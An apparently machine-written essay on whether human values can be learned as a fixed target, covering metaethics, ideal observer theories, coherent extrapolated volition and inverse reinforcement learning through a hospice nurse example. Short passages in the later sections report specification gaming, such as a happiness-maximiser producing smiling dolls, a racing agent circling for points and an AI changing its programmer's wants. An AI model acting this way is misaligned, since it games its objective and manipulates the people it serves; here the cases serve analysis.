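# Can human values be learned as a fixed target, or only understood from within practices?

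## What the question asks

Value learning is a family of methods by which an AI system infers what people value from their behaviour, choices or statements, instead of having its designers specify those values in advance. The methods usually presuppose a fixed target, a set of values that exists before the learning begins and that someone with the right evidence could recover. Philosophers disagreed about whether values are like that long before anyone tried to build such a system. Some hold that ethical judgements report facts, which a well-placed observer could work out. Others hold that these judgements express a practical perspective, the standpoint of someone who has to act and sees some features of a situation as reasons. On their view, people have that perspective only by living and acting in certain ways.

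Suppose a dying man in a hospice asks the night nurse how long he has left. She has read the doctor's estimate of about a week, but she judges that a blunt answer would be unkind, so she sits down beside him and asks what has been on his mind. The evening before, a woman on the same corridor asked the same question, and the nurse told her at once, because the woman needed to know whether her sister could get there in time.

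The nurse's judgement about the man means more than that the number would upset him, since it upset the woman too, and the nurse thought plain speech was kind in her case. The nurse may not be able to give any rule that covers both patients. A machine could start by using the patient's words, his history and the hour to predict when nurses call an answer unkind. But it might predict well for a bad reason. If relatives mostly visit by day, and patients with urgent arrangements to make mostly ask while relatives are there, a system could learn that numbers are unkind at night, and it would then get the woman's case wrong. The nurse knows which details matter and why, and she acts on them. People disagree about whether that knowledge is simply more information, which a machine could in principle acquire from records, or something that comes only with doing the work.

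A value is something that a person or group considers good and worth promoting or protecting, such as honesty or the man's peace of mind. A preference is a ranking of one option above another. A norm is a rule that forbids, permits or requires actions; the hospice may have one against lying about a prognosis. A practice is a shared, continuing activity, such as nursing, with its own standards for doing it well. "Unkind" is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "tactful", "selfish" and "cruel" as other examples, and contrasts them with thin concepts such as "right", "bad" and "ought", which describe much less.

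Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values and intentions, often treats values and preferences as the same thing. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers that cite influential work on training models with human feedback. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. This sample leans towards preference-based methods, so the figures describe that tradition better than the whole field. Treating the two as the same assumes, as Li (2026) puts it in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, that preferences are concrete manifestations of values, so that a machine aligned with preferences is aligned with values. The dying man's question shows how the two can differ. At face value, it reveals a preference for a number,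 but what he values at that moment may be company.

### Fact or stance

The nurse's judgement, "that would be unkind", raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether it reports a fact or expresses a practical stance. This question belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and what, if anything, makes them true. The second, about method, is whether anyone can infer the content of the judgement from evidence and give it to a system as an objective. The objective could be a reward function, which gives each outcome or action a score that the system tries to maximise.

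In metaethics, cognitivism is the view that moral judgements are beliefs and can be true or false. Non-cognitivism denies this and holds that they express attitudes closer to desire, approval or disapproval. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* explains the contrast by direction of fit, meaning that a belief ought to match the world, whereas a desire is for the world to match it.

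Non-cognitivists distinguish expressing an attitude from reporting that one has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* illustrates this with dislike, which a person can show by saying "I dislike it" or by booing. Suppose a colleague blurts out the number to the dying man. The nurse could say afterwards that she disapproves, which would be true or false depending on her state of mind, or she could wince. For many non-cognitivists, "that was unkind" is more like the wince. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, points out that non-cognitivism still leaves room for moral reasoning, because attitudes can stand in logical relations and a person can hold them inconsistently.

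Moral realism goes further than cognitivism by holding that some moral judgements are true. The usual, stronger version adds that they are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about the matter. A cognitivist can reject this. An error theorist agrees that moral judgements are beliefs but thinks they are all false. A subjectivist may take "unkind" to mean "I disapprove of it", so that the nurse's judgement can be true, but as a report of the nurse's own disapproval.

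Thick concepts such as "brave" and "unkind" complicate the choice between fact and stance, because a judgement that uses one may both state a fact and express a stance. Some non-cognitivists hold that calling someone brave both attributes a natural property, such as fearlessness, and expresses approval of that person. If "unkind" divides in the same way, a machine could learn the descriptive part and attach a negative score to it. Whether it does divide is contested, and much of the dispute about value learning depends on the answer.

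### Detecting value and making it

Between robust realism and non-cognitivism lies response-dependence. On this view an action is unkind because suitable people would respond to it in a certain way under suitable conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* traces the idea to Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all and only pious acts. They disagree about why. Socrates thinks the gods love such acts because the acts are pious, and Euthyphro thinks the acts are pious because the gods love them. The philosopher Crispin Wright puts the shared ground in a general form:

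x is F ↔ S judges that x is F, under certain conditions

Here F is some quality and S is the judge. The formula can be read from left to right, so that S detects F, as a careful person detects that a table is square, or from right to left, so that S's judgements make x F, which is a common account of colour. The formula is neutral between these readings.

The direction matters for a machine. If good nurses detect unkindness, they could all be slightly off, as instruments can be, and a system with better access to the facts might correct them. If their responses constitute unkindness, the system has nothing further to consult and has to model the nurses. Even then, the nurses could go wrong on a bad night, because only responses under suitable conditions count. The same ambiguity applies to the ideal observer, an imagined judge who is calm, impartial and fully informed about non-moral facts.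 *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004) groups theories that appeal to such a judge with other response-based accounts of morality, including John McDowell's, although his view of ethical judgement as a practical perspective is otherwise very different.

Wright tested the idea on a judgement close to the nurse's, that a remark by someone called Jones was "culpably insensitive". To judge this reliably, he said, a person would need to attend to Jones's motives and the foreseeable consequences, make no errors of logic or non-moral fact, and be morally suitable, meaning that they have the right principles or sentiments. Nobody can identify a morally suitable judge without already relying on some moral view. By contrast, judging whether a piece of cloth is red requires good light and normal eyes, and an experimenter can check for both without settling which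 things are red. Wright concluded that moral qualities are like neither colour nor shape. A team that trains a system on the judgements of "good nurses" faces a similar difficulty, because it must first decide which nurses are good.

### Why one answer does not settle the other

Suppose that realism is true and a blunt answer really would be unkind to the dying man, but the staff of his hospice have for years told every patient the number at once, sincerely believing this is respectful. A system that learns from their conduct will learn to be blunt, and more records of the same conduct will only reinforce the mistake, even though there is a moral fact to be learned. Spizzirri (2025) makes the general point in *The Specification Trap* that realism does not settle which moral facts are the correct ones and provides no method for getting from behavioural data to correct values. He grants that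 if realism is true, alignment becomes a problem of estimation, but he leaves open whether anyone can solve it.

Allan Gibbard, a leading non-cognitivist, provides a case in the other direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 1990 account holds that to call an action irrational is roughly to express one's acceptance of a system of norms that forbids it. Gibbard then explains moral judgements in terms of judgements about when guilt and resentment would be rational. On this account, the nurse reports no moral fact when she gives her verdict, but it is a psychological fact that she accepts certain norms. Norms in Gibbard's sense sort actions under naturalistic descriptions, such as who asked, what the speaker replied and what the patient already knew. Someone who watched her with enough patients might reconstruct how she sorts actions and give the result to a machine.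 The reconstruction could have gaps, because Gibbard allows that a speaker may have no determinate system of norms in mind.

*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) connects the two questions more closely. It argues that designers must adopt some assumption about the existence of moral facts before a system can successfully learn human values, because those values conflict and resolving the conflicts takes normative assumptions. The premise seems right. If two nurses disagree about the dying man, someone has to decide whose judgement the system should follow. But a realist and a non-cognitivist could both choose the nurse with more experience of dying patients, and so train the same system, while still disagreeing about what it would mean for that nurse to be mistaken.

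Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, also thinks that the metaethical debate has limited significance for design. In practice, he argues, designers would have to align a system with some set of beliefs about value, not with value itself. If moral facts exist and people's beliefs track them, that is a good reason to use those beliefs. If there are no such facts, there is a different reason to use a community's shared ideals, which is that they help its members cooperate and settle conflicts. A non-cognitivist would say "attitudes" instead of "beliefs", but Gabriel's point still applies, because the hospice could only give a machine a record of what its staff consider unkind.

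Gabriel does not think such a record would be enough. People can be mistaken, so a system cannot become ethical just by learning from their existing choices, and someone must still decide whose conduct it should learn from. He sees the central task as finding fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse. Dale and Saad give metaethics a larger role in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. Debunking arguments start from the claim that evolution shaped our moral beliefs for reasons unconnected with their truth, and Dale and Saad hold that these arguments challenge the way researchers pose the alignment problem. If the arguments succeed, they weaken Gabriel's first reason for relying on people's beliefs, though his second, about cooperation, does not depend on those beliefs being true.

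### Four assumptions in a "fixed target"

The method question is really several questions, because the phrase "fixed target" covers four assumptions.

One assumption is that behaviour, choices and statements carry enough information for someone to work out the values behind them. The hospice log may show only that the nurse did not give the man a number. Kindness, tiredness or fear of a complaint would each explain that. Of the papers Smart and colleagues read, 90% treated values as measurable, and their annotators agreed on this item about 89% of the time.

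Another assumption is that values are determinate, so there is an answer to find. Suppose the man's daughter begs the nurse to keep the number from him, while he seems half to want it. After careful thought, the nurse might conclude that neither choice is better and that they are not equally good either. She will still either tell him or not, and an observer who reads her choice as a ranking will record one she does not hold. More evidence can show an observer what her values are, but it cannot settle a comparison that those values leave open.

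A fixed target must also stay the same while the system learns it. If a machine drafts the hospice's answers for a year, patients may come to expect a number straight away, and evasion may begin to seem unkind. Smart and colleagues classed 53% of the papers they examined as treating values as static. That figure deserves little weight, because their scheme counted a paper as static even if it only failed to explain how values change, and the annotators agreed on this item only 51% of the time.

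Finally, an outsider who takes no part in the care of the dying must be able to learn the target. This requirement differs from recoverability because a full transcript of the night might give another hospice nurse ample evidence but be of little use to a reader who cannot tell which details bear on kindness.

A theorist may accept some of these assumptions and reject others. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) treats extracting values from human behaviour as essential but also insists that systems adapt as values change, so it keeps recoverability and gives up stability. Spizzirri objects to specifying values only when the specification has stopped responding to the process it governs. A realist might think that there is always a fact about what kindness requires but that only experienced carers can see it, which keeps determinacy and denies access to outsiders.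 In practice, if only stability fails, a system must keep learning after release. If outsiders cannot grasp the values at all, a longer log from the same hospice will not help, and designers would have to ask whether a machine could take part in the nurses' work.

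## Values as what an ideal observer would approve

Suppose the night nurse and a colleague disagree about whether it was wrong to give the dying man a number. Neither knows everything about him, both are tired, and each has a stake in having acted well. One way to give their dispute a definite answer is to ask what a judge without these limits would think. Readers have found versions of this idea in David Hume and Adam Smith, and R. M. Hare gave an "archangel" a similar role, as Jason Kawall recounts. The best-known defence is the American philosopher Roderick Firth's 1952 essay, "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer".

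### Firth's observer

Firth proposed that a moral statement means that any ideal observer would react in a certain way under certain conditions. Calling an act wrong, for instance, might mean that any such observer would disapprove of it. The statement can be true even if no ideal observer exists, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

Firth took the observer's traits from how people already criticise moral judgements. They discount a verdict when the judge did not know what happened, so the observer knows all the non-moral facts. Firth left out knowledge of moral facts because the analysis would otherwise be circular, explaining wrongness by the disapproval of someone who already knew what was wrong. People can also know a fact without taking it in, as when a nurse at the end of a double shift knows that a patient is frightened but does not picture the night ahead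 of him. The observer is therefore "omnipercipient", able to imagine every relevant fact vividly and all at once.

The ideal observer is disinterested, so he has no stake in any particular person's getting their way, and dispassionate, so he feels no anger or affection towards particular people. The dying man's daughter might be neither. His reactions are consistent, so he does not approve of an act one day and condemn it the next. He is otherwise a normal human being, which matters because a creature with perfect information and no human feelings might not react at all.

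Crispin Wright complains that nobody can pick out a morally suitable judge without already relying on some moral view. Firth's list is relevant because none of its traits looks moral, except perhaps "normal". To apply that one, someone has to decide whether an unusual lack of pity is a defect or merely uncommon.

Firth called his theory absolutist because its analysis contains no "I" or "we" whose reference shifts with the speaker. On a subjectivist reading, the nurse and her colleague would each be reporting whether she herself disapproves, so both could be right and they would not be disagreeing. On Firth's theory, they are making opposite claims about how any ideal observer would react, and they cannot both be right. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory on the grounds that it links moral truth to a mind's reactions and can still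 account for real disagreement.

Firth's analysis does not by itself guarantee that a moral question has an answer. If two observers with every trait on his list reacted differently, neither reaction would be one that every ideal observer would have. The reason to expect agreement is that ideal observers are free of the ignorance, partiality, passing anger and poor imagination that cause much ordinary moral disagreement, and otherwise share the psychology of normal people.

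### Idealising the person

An impartial judge is better suited to questions of right and wrong than to the question of what would be good for a particular person, which depends heavily on what that person is like. Several philosophers have therefore idealised the person instead, which means replacing the person's actual attitudes with those the person would have if better informed and more reflective.

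In 1959 Richard Brandt explained "better" by what an informed, imaginative, impartial and calm person would prefer. Twenty years later he asked instead which of a person's own desires are rational. His test was "cognitive psychotherapy", which consists of confronting desires with relevant information (quoted in Murphy 1999). He counted a desire as irrational if it could not survive clear and repeated attention to the facts. He summarized the standard as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995).

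Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor weighing an offer from Los Angeles. The professor would prefer the new post if the thought of leaving Harvard did not appal him, and the therapy might well extinguish this aversion. If so, the preference that counts is the one he would have without the aversion.

Peter Railton made the fullest attempt to turn this approach into a form of moral realism. In *Facts and Values* (1986), he argued that the distinction between facts and values rests on surprisingly insecure foundations. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he used the example of a traveller called Lonnie to work out what a fact about someone's good could be.

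Railton imagines Lonnie, a traveller abroad who is homesick and ill and craves a glass of milk. He then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete information about his body, mind, history and circumstances. Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is dehydrated, which travellers often cannot tell from how they feel, and that milk would make this worse. He knows that clear fluids would soon help, even with the homesickness, and also how distasteful Lonnie would find them. Taking all this into account, Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

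Railton asks what the fully informed Lonnie-Plus would want if he were in Lonnie's position, because what Lonnie-Plus wants now could mislead. For example, Lonnie-Plus has no use for more information because he already has all of it, but Lonnie might badly need some. Railton admits that fully informing a person could also disturb the psychology that the exercise is supposed to measure.

*Ideal Decisions* (2005), a blog post, applies the question from Plato's *Euthyphro* to theories of this kind: is something in my interests because my ideal self would choose it, or would he choose it because it is in my interests? Railton's answer is that a set of facts about Lonnie's constitution and circumstances, which he calls the reduction basis, makes it true that Lonnie needs clear fluids and also explains what Lonnie-Plus would want. He compares this to radioactive decay, where a perfectly informed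 physicist might assign a probability of one fifth to a certain event, but the laws of physics make that the probability and the physicist's confidence only reflects it.

In Wright's terms, the ideal self detects the person's good. But the facts it detects are about a creature with desires, and Railton says that this kind of value exists only because humans do. He regards a person's interests as objective in the way that their weight is, even though past choices helped to produce both. This would suit value learning, because we could then investigate someone's good empirically.

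Railton also thinks that these facts explain how people fare and what they come to want. Another dehydrated traveller, Tad, happens to want clear fluids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie drinks his milk and feels worse. Believing that milk was good for him would not have helped Lonnie. Later he notices a sign for 7-Up, buys some because it is familiar, and wakes the next morning feeling much better. After several such trips he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, perhaps without knowing why. Railton calls this the wants/interests mechanism. It is unreliable, and he accepts that people can live normal lives without discovering some of their most basic interests.

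Whether there is a definite fact about what Lonnie-Plus would want is a harder question, and Railton only begins to answer it. People readily accept definite claims about small changes of belief, for example, that if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A long series of such changes might lead to Lonnie-Plus, if their order makes no difference. Railton also observes that as people's beliefs become more alike, their desires tend to as well, so a complete set of beliefs might fix a person's desires too. He calls each condition a big "if".

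Some of Lonnie-Plus's wants might tie for best, which Railton considers pluralism, not a defect. Rosati (1995) notes that such accounts seem to solve the problem of comparing incommensurable lives (lives with no evident common scale) because an informed self could rank them, even if nobody can use that ranking to choose.

On this theory, a person's good need not be morally good. Railton allows that some people may be so constituted that they need things others find repulsive in order to flourish. He therefore explains rightness separately, as what it would be rational to approve of if everyone's interests counted equally and the information were full and vivid. This requires comparing interests between people, and Railton assumes that informed people would give fairly stable answers when asked whether being one person with a certain interest satisfied would matter more to them than being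 another person with a different interest satisfied. The criterion is the same everywhere, but he expects it to favour different norms in different societies, and he says nobody can know in advance how much of morality it will settle.

### Lewis, Smith and the question of who "we" are

Hume described a "sensible knave" who cheats whenever it pays. Railton thinks the knave can sincerely agree that his conduct is unjust and reasonably ask why that should matter to him. Michael Smith thinks this concedes too much. He sets out what he calls the moral problem in the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). Moral judgements seem to express beliefs and to motivate anyone who sincerely makes them. But motivation requires desire, and no belief about the world seems to guarantee a desire.

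A dispositional theory analyses value in terms of what people would favour under suitable conditions. On this view, moral judgements are beliefs about people's own possible attitudes, which connects them with desire. Smith accepts that despair or exhaustion can break this connection and leave someone unmoved by what they judge desirable, and he counts that as a form of irrationality.

In *Dispositional theories of value* (2009), a reprint of his symposium paper, David Lewis defines a value, roughly, as anything of the right kind that we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He took valuing something to be desiring to desire it, and ideal conditions to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing being valued. The definition also depends on who "we" are, unless all human beings share the relevant dispositions. If they don't, there might be values for particular populations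 but no values without qualification, a possibility Lewis left open.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that claims about reasons presuppose that all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. His argument was that people who disagree about what someone has reason to do take themselves to be disagreeing about a single matter. If each of them meant only "a reason relative to my desires", they would be talking past each other. For Smith, full rationality requires true beliefs and a search for general principles that would make a person's desires more coherent and unified. This search is supposed to move people beyond the desires they happen to start with.

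Smith's evidence is the moral agreement that argument has already produced, for example on slavery. That agreement shows that reflection can bring people's views closer together, which is much weaker than showing that every fully rational agent would want the same things. Smith accepted that if such agents would not converge, there are no moral facts of the kind people assume.

### Facts that depend on nobody's response

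Robust moral realists think this view gets the order of explanation wrong. Russ Shafer-Landau, in *Moral Realism: A Defence* (2003), holds that not even an ideal observer's attitudes make moral claims true. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that reasons depend on the nature of things such as pain, not on people's desires. In his example, a man knows everything about some agony he will suffer later, has reasoned without error, and does not care. If reasons came from informed desires, he would have no reason to avoid the agony, which Parfit found incredible. The case is about where reasons come from, so a defender of informed desire cannot answer it by replying that hardly anyone is like that.

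A robust realist can still consult an ideal observer. Parfit expected that people who knew the relevant non-moral facts, reflected carefully and escaped distorting influences would reach similar moral beliefs. He would treat such agreement as evidence of a moral truth that doesn't depend on it, whereas Firth holds that the agreement of ideal observers makes a moral claim true. The two could therefore give a designer the same practical advice while disagreeing about whether a perfectly informed and impartial judge could be mistaken, which Firth's definition rules out.

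### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposes using idealisation to determine what a superintelligent AI should aim at. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. In an obvious sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what someone wants in this sense their volition. A Fred who knew where the diamond was would differ so little from the actual Fred that people hardly notice the extrapolation.

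In a case that goes further, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, and the reason he gives is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

For humanity as a whole, the target is what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The last condition is included because someone reflecting alone would miss what people learn from one another. The system extrapolates the psychology by which people reach decisions, including their emotions and moral arguments. It must also consider which of their desires people would want it to count.

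Yudkowsky names three problems that can arise in extrapolating what a person would want. Spread is unpredictability in what the person would come to want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone wants a banana only until he has one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Coherence is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, with little muddle or spread on the point in question and no strong opposition. It differs from a majority vote because a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60%.

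Yudkowsky also wanted the system to require more agreement before steering the world towards a narrow outcome than before preventing one. An 80% chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now understand, would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with it but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If humanity's volition proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the system should stop rather than guess. Before finishing the document, he came to see the rules about coherence and influence as optional additions, because they might make it too hard to replace a poor starting procedure with a better one.

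The proposal relies less than Firth's analysis does on moral questions having determinate answers. Under it, answers come from where people's volitions converge, and options stay open where humanity's course is still unpredictable. Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there was a grand unifying theory of morality to find.

### "Right" as a fixed question

A machine that gives people whatever they want has an incentive to change what they want. In an example from Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), an AI assigns a score of 20 to a world with twenty units of X and a programmer who weakly wants X. It assigns 60 to a world with thirty units of Y and a programmer who strongly wants Y. If X is scarce and Y is iron atoms, the AI scores highest by making the programmer strongly want iron. A ban on altering the programmer would not solve the problem, because even talking to someone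 alters them.

Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake with two calculators. When someone presses "2", "+" and "3", an ordinary calculator computes 2 + 3 and can get the answer wrong. The other computes what it will itself display in response to those keys, so whatever it displays is correct. He argues that people who wonder what is right are like the ordinary calculator. They are asking something like what will keep their friends from harm, how everyone can have more fun, and about a thousand other things, rather than what they will decide.

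On this view, "right" refers to that question. Nobody could write the question out in full, but it stays the same while people's opinions about the answer change. Moral arguments can even change what people accept as a moral argument, because such changes grow out of the same starting point. One reader asked what an AI should do if somebody reprogrammed everyone to like murder. Yudkowsky's account implies that murder would still be wrong, in the present sense of the word.

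The post was a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had summarised Yudkowsky's position as "I should do X" means "I would attempt X if I were fully informed". Yudkowsky rejected this summary because it defines what someone should do by what they would do, as the second calculator does. Ord then asked where each person's fixed question comes from. If it comes from what the person would want after hearing the best arguments, it may have to be tied to a particular time. Ord asked whether someone whose values change meant something different by "should" before the change, or was mistaken at one of the two times.

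This is a serious difficulty, because in 2004 Yudkowsky had said that all he could do was take the reply he would give if he knew more and were a better person, and call it the right answer. That is close to Ord's summary. The two texts are consistent if extrapolation is a method for discovering the question a person already embodies. Someone would still have to say which changes in a person help to answer that question and which replace it with a different one.

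### Error, progress and advice

Ideal observer theories allow a whole group to be wrong about what is right. If a hospice's staff all believed in blunt answers, an ideal observer could still disapprove, and a fully informed patient could want something that nobody there offers. The staff could not be wrong if people's approval were enough to make an act right. Railton adds that a shared error can have effects before anyone notices it. He expects a society that believes itself just while discounting one group's interests to be liable to alienation, low morale and failing authority. He thinks these effects help explain why people later come to see it as unjust.

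Railton uses the same discontent to explain moral progress. Groups whose interests a society ignores may press for their inclusion, as in the rebellions against feudal estates and the movements for the vote and for collective bargaining. He does not claim that this always succeeds. Plantation slavery in the New World arose late in history and lasted for centuries, and children and future generations cannot mobilise at all. A sceptic could accept this history and still deny that wrongness consists in neglecting people's interests, and Railton concedes that he has no proof that it does.

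Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to run far enough to anticipate progress. Many people now look back with horror on the time when black passengers had to sit at the back of the bus, and he wants to find present practices that will seem as bad later. He suggests that keeping chimpanzees in cages may be one.

Rosati calls the theories of Brandt and Railton "Ideal Advisor" accounts, and they explain why people seek advice. Someone who wants a thing but doubts whether it is good for them usually suspects that they have missed something. Learning that they would still want it with full information would ease the doubt, and learning that they wouldn't would deepen it. But a real adviser, unlike Railton's Lonnie-Plus, is a third party without full information, and Railton predicts that people will ordinarily judge their own interests better than third parties do, other things being equal.

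Yudkowsky sets a stricter limit for human advisers than for a powerful machine. Advisers should not extrapolate a friend's volition beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering for others' own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the adviser should accept that. But he thinks a powerful machine would not be helping the friend if it explained why a wish was dangerous and then granted it anyway.

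## Value learning: inferring a target from human choices

Because nobody can consult an ideal observer or Lonnie-Plus, people who build machines have to start from what actual people do, say and choose, even though those people are often tired and misinformed. Value learning usually treats this behavior as evidence that a machine can use to estimate a reward function.

### Why not write the values down?

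Designers could instead state a goal and leave the machine to pursue it. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, argues that this fails because a goal simple enough to state leaves out most of what people care about. He discusses Bill Hibbard's 2001 suggestion to train a system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then build a more intelligent system that produces as much recognised happiness as it can. Such a system would do best by manufacturing vast numbers of cheap animatronic dolls that set off the recogniser. The goal doesn't specify the size or moral worth of whatever is smiling, so the system can push both to any extreme that raises the count. If the designers rule out dolls, it could drug people, and if they rule out drugs, it could stimulate the pleasure centres of human brains. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

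Much weaker systems exploit gaps of this kind. Gabriel mentions a program designed to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners. It went in circles, scoring highly but never finishing the race.

In his paper, Soares assumes without argument Yudkowsky's view that human values are complex, because no simple principle generates them all, and fragile, because a failure on one dimension could destroy nearly everything worth having. If this view is right, writing the values down correctly by hand is close to hopeless. Nobody can write down a rule for spotting a cat in a video either, but trained recognisers can spot one. Soares therefore considers training a machine on examples of outcomes labelled by how good they are, and letting it generalise.

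The analogy with cats holds only if people agree on the labels. They agree about which videos contain a cat, but two nurses may label the same blunt answer differently. Even with agreed labels, a learner can pick up the wrong pattern. Soares retells a parable about a classifier that seemed to detect tanks hidden among trees but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographers had taken the pictures with tanks and the pictures without them on different days. A hospice system that learns that giving numbers at night is unkind has made the same mistake. Soares wants a system that can identify what its examples leave open and ask its operators about it, but he sees no easy way to make it ask the right questions. It might ask at length about wind patterns and hills before asking whether happy-looking figures need brains.

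### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible under a function the designers supply. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms that assume the observed person acts optimally. If the night nurse sits down with the dying man when she could have told him the number, then sitting down must be worth at least as much to her as telling him. Each choice yields inequalities of this kind, and the system discards every reward function that violates them. Many functions usually remain, including the one that assigns zero to everything. Ng and Russell chose among them with a heuristic, preferring a reward function under which the observed behaviour scores much higher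 than the alternatives.

Strict optimality makes no allowance for mistakes, so a single lapse at the end of a double shift could rule out the nurse's actual values. Later researchers often assume instead that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but do not always choose the best. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the assumption like this:

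P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, the sum runs over every option the person had, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better ones. When β is zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best option.

The system can then use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate reward function according to how well it predicted what the person did. Suppose the system considers only two hypotheses about the nurse: she values company one point above candour, or candour one point above company. It gives them even odds and sets β at 1. She would sit down with a patient about 73% of the time under the first hypothesis and about 27% under the second. Seeing her sit down once makes the "company" hypothesis 73% likely, and seeing it three times makes it 95% likely. If she then tells a fourth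 patient the number straight away, the probability falls to 88%.

But the fourth patient might be the woman who needed to know whether her sister could get there in time. If so, the nurse was frank because she saw that this case was different, not by mistake. Neither hypothesis takes the sister into account, so if "company" is the better of the two, the system has to count the nurse's frankness as an error. Whether the method can distinguish a mistake from a choice made for a reason depends on which features of the situation the designers let the reward function use.

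*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recounts the formula's long history in psychology and economics. Jeon et al. also derive it as the distribution that assumes the least about a person's choices beyond their coming, on average, within a certain margin of the best available reward. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that the model is useful but argues that noise cannot explain all the ways people fall short of their best choice. It also denies that human motivation reduces to preferences or a utility function. If so, even a perfect model of people's errors would leave out part of what motivates them.

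Researchers can keep a fixed target without assuming that people already know what they want. In one model from *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), a person who is still finding out chooses noisily based on their current estimate of the reward, which may start out badly wrong. Their total error must grow more slowly than time, so that the average error shrinks towards zero and the estimates approach a "true reward function", R*, which stays fixed while the person's opinions change.

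Jeon and co-authors show that much behaviour that nobody intends as feedback fits the same formula, once designers specify what the person could have done instead. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot should infer that what it was about to do had a low reward. Shoes lined up neatly by a door are evidence that somebody cares where they go. The method is risky when designers get the alternatives wrong. If a system assumes the nurse could have stayed for an hour when two other patients were calling for her, it will interpret her short visit as indifference.

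### Learning as a cooperative game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses coffee-making to illustrate another problem with a robot that only watches people. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where the spare supplies are or what to do about a pot left too long on the heat. The robot also shouldn't simply adopt her reward function, because it would then try to get coffee for itself.

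"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes value learning as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter, θ, representing what the human cares about. Only the human observes θ, although both players know how likely each of its possible values is. Both do better if the human teaches the robot about θ and the robot learns from her, so nobody has to program teaching or learning as a separate aim.

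In one of their examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any mix, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, and the robot starts with every value of θ equally likely and expects the human to do what would be best if she were working alone. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. If she does that here, the robot infers that θ is between 0.5 and 1 and makes 90 paperclips, for a total reward of 92 × 0.52, or about 47.8. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. She gives up 0.04 on her own two items, but the total reward rises by more than 3.

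Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors prove that expert demonstration is, in general, not the best way to teach a robot, even one that expects it. They also prove that the robot can play optimally without the whole history, using only the current state of the world and its current probabilities for θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the fact that the human knows θ to make the game exponentially easier to solve. They could then relax the assumption that the human is rational. In their larger problems, the human still taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

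The game's target, θ, is explicitly defined as "static", and the human observes it before she acts. The man in the hospice who half wants to know how long he has left may have no preference definite enough to observe.

Russell, who also worked on the cooperative game, condensed the approach into three principles in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. He uses "preferences" broadly, for everything a person might care about.

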